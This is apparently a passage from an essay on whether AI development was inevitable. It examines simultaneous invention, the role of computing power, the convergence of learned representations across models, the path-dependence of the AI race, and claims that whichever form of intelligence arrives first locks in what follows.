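*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the Mechanize post that Drago criticised, argues that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. Its writers have an interest in this conclusion, since the post ends with an advertisement for engineers to help automate the economy, but their examples deserve an answer.

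In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Kelly (2010) argues that inventors are close to interchangeable, citing 1,546 cases of parallel invention collected by the psychologist Dean Simonton.

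The telephone case suggests different answers to the first two rerun questions. The patent office recorded Bell's application fifth and Gray's filing thirty-ninth on the same day. In a rerun, Gray might have become the famous inventor, but people would have had much the same telephone. The first AI assistants also appeared close together. By the end of 2022, OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had each trained one.

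But these inventors started from much of the same knowledge. Bell and Gray both knew the telegraph. The four AI developers had read the same papers, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that the next step was nearly inevitable given the steps before it, but much weaker evidence that a rerun starting in 1950 would have reached the same point.

Lists of double discoveries also leave out the ideas nobody found. Suppose that researchers independently discover each possible idea once on average, with the number of discoveries varying by chance according to a Poisson distribution. About 37 percent of ideas then go undiscovered, 37 percent are discovered once and 26 percent are discovered more than once. A rerun of history would miss about 37 percent of the ideas found the first time. A historian could still mistake this record for strong evidence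 that discoveries are inevitable, because 42 percent of the known ones were made at least twice.

Civilisations that had no contact are a better test. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for more than 10,000 years when they met, and both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues accept that details varied. Several civilisations invented writing, for example, but Mesopotamians wrote on clay and the Chinese on bamboo. What an AI system refuses to do might be another detail that would differ if history were rerun.

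Barnett and colleagues also say that some countries have been able to restrict nuclear power because other sources supply electricity at a similar cost, which makes it easy to give up. They think restraint fails when a technology has no substitute, as with nuclear weapons. But a safer AI assistant is often a close substitute for a less safe one, so by their reasoning, a government should find it much easier to choose between the two than to stop automation. Their argument therefore better supports the claim that very capable AI will arrive than any claim about how safe it will be. Drago's rebuttal, published by the Cosmos Institute, similarly calls for an AI equivalent of renewable energy.

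### Does computing power decide?

Another argument for convergence is that computing power matters more than method. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. If he is right, developers who rely on specialized methods will fall behind, and the rest will use similar general methods on as many chips as they can buy.

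Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This suggests that nobody could have built such a model much earlier, but it doesn't show how long other developers would have taken without OpenAI. That depends on how close they were and whether they would have spent as much on a single model with no example to follow.

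The argument also treats the available chips as a given, although demand for video games helped determine what kind were available. And it is barely relevant to what a model will refuse to do.

### Do separately trained models become alike?

Researchers can compare what separately trained models have learned. A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a long list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that the network treats as similar get similar numbers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even when some models learn from text and others from images. They suggested this happens because all the models approach the same statistical picture of the world.

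Whether this is true depends on how one measures similarity. One method finds the nearest neighbours of an input in each model and counts how many they have in common. If the five inputs closest to "dog" in one model include three of the five closest in another, the overlap is 60 percent. A second method, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares the whole arrangement. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model, after an adjustment for averages, and $L_{ij}$ their similarity in the other. Then

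$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2\,\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}},$$

which is 1 if the two patterns are the same.

Larger networks can score higher on such measures without having learned anything more in common. Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this when they retested the idea in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The correction largely removed the growth of CKA with model size, but neighbour overlap still grew, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle*. More capable models thus seem to increasingly agree on which things are close to each other, without agreeing on the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also describes the local agreement as robust.

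Unlike history, a training run can be repeated. Shi and colleagues trained simplified models thousands of times and found that the training procedure and objective determine which similarities reliably recur. If developers in another history had trained their models differently, the models might have agreed on less.

Shared architecture may also explain much of the resemblance. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. Trained models had a CKA similarity of 0.612 with each other, while models with random weights had 0.864, so training had made them less alike. The exact gap is doubtful because CKA did badly in the other tests. Still, agreement among transformers is weak evidence about a rerun in which a different architecture had replaced the recurrent network.

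Brains would make a more independent comparison because they don't share the models' transformer design. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if the hypothesis is right, larger models should match recordings of brain activity more closely than smaller ones do. Even this comparison isn't fully independent, because language models learn from text that people wrote.

Models can also agree because they have learned the same spurious correlation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against mistaking such a correlation for real representation. For instance, two image models might both represent cows as close to grass only because photographs usually show them together.

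Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour, which is the more serious problem for safety. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that models with similar representations can disagree in their reasoning. It compares them to mammals, whose early visual systems are much alike although their planning and decision-making differ greatly. Two AI models could have almost the same representation of a nerve agent, yet one could refuse to explain how to make it while the other helps.

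### How contingent is the race itself?

Two commenters on a 2025 LessWrong post, *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, disagreed about whether the race to build human-level AI agents was inevitable. One, a co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, thought the race was closer to 50 percent path-dependent than to 5 percent. The commenter reasoned that the major laboratories act on particular beliefs about how soon such AI will arrive, which the industry might not have held in another history.

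The other commenter had come to see the race as much less path-dependent after watching computing power increase hugely and general methods succeed. They also expected full automation to provide more than 99 percent of AI's value, which would make any approach built around human workers hard to sustain.

"50 percent path-dependent" is a judgement that could mean several things. Half of all reruns might include such a race by now, or nearly all might include one eventually, but with half starting much later. The two writers disagree less if one is thinking about when the race starts and the other about whether it ever does.

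Google's history gives each view some support. Google held back its own chatbot but hurried to respond to ChatGPT, so it was evidently hard to stay out once another company had started. A later start might have given governments more time to prepare, but safety researchers would have had less capable systems to study in the meantime.

### Does the order of arrival fix what follows?

Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, makes the much stronger claim that whichever comes first, artificial general intelligence or decentralized collective intelligence, will make a later change to the other infeasible. Williams expects artificial general intelligence to concentrate power, whereas in decentralized collective intelligence many participants solve problems together without central control. Williams argues that early centralized systems would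 accumulate resources and reward further competition, while cooperation would need support from the start.

These are reasonable grounds for expecting an early advantage to last, but they don't show that it is irreversible. Williams compares the change to a phase transition in physics, but phase transitions can be reversed, as when ice melts. The paper's formal definitions, which describe intelligence through functions such as storing and recalling information, don't imply that either outcome is permanent.

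Central control of AI might have a tipping point, like the share of careful companies in the race game. The share of AI under central control would then grow if it started above some threshold and shrink if it started below it. The outcome would depend heavily on the starting share, but a law that later broke up the central systems could reverse it by pushing their share below the threshold. Nobody could call the outcome irreversible without knowing where the threshold is and showing that no likely shock could push the share across it.

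It is also hard to say which kind came first. Science and open-source software already let many people solve problems without central control, and both are older than today's AI. Williams would need to say how much decentralized intelligence counts as enough. The paper proposes simulations and historical case studies as tests, and irreversibility remains a conjecture until someone carries them out.

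### Why one history cannot settle it

Even a complete record of how AI developed would not show whether the same kinds of AI would prevail again. Suppose that ten architectures might have succeeded after 2017. One person believes that technical facts favoured one of them so strongly that it would win every rerun, though nobody could have known which. Another believes that each of the ten is equally likely to win any rerun. Both would have given the transformer a one in ten chance beforehand, so its success gives no reason to prefer either view. If the transformer also won in a second, independent history, the odds in favour of the first view would rise tenfold.

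Salganik and colleagues point out that when people can see each other's choices, they seem to agree more about what is good, so success looks predictable in hindsight. Someone who had seen only one of the eight worlds would probably have thought its hit songs were especially good.

The same events can also support opposite conclusions. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that science is stuck with frameworks that small changes cannot improve, even though better ones exist. One of his examples is the theory of how wings produce lift. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a version in 1894, but the Cambridge establishment dismissed it. German researchers developed similar ideas, which the British eventually accepted. Mabrok thinks this shows how status and war influence science. But it could equally be a case of delayed convergence, since both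 countries ended up with a theory that worked. His wider claim is hard to test, because nobody can show that a better framework exists without finding it, and scientists could then adopt it.

China is the closest comparison we have to a rerun of AI's history. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, and other firms lead the market. Their models are also mostly transformers, and they behave like Western assistants in many ways but refuse more political questions. This is roughly what one would expect if the choice of leading firms and some model behaviour depended on circumstances, but developers tended to arrive at the same architecture regardless. However, Chinese developers read Western research, and at least one of their models was trained on ChatGPT's output, so the similarities may come from copying.

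Predictions would be better evidence than explanations made afterwards. Someone who believes in convergence could predict which architecture will replace the transformer, or which safeguards every developer will have adopted in five years. A good record of such predictions would support convergence from today's starting point, but it would not show what would have happened if Google had released its chatbot in 2021.
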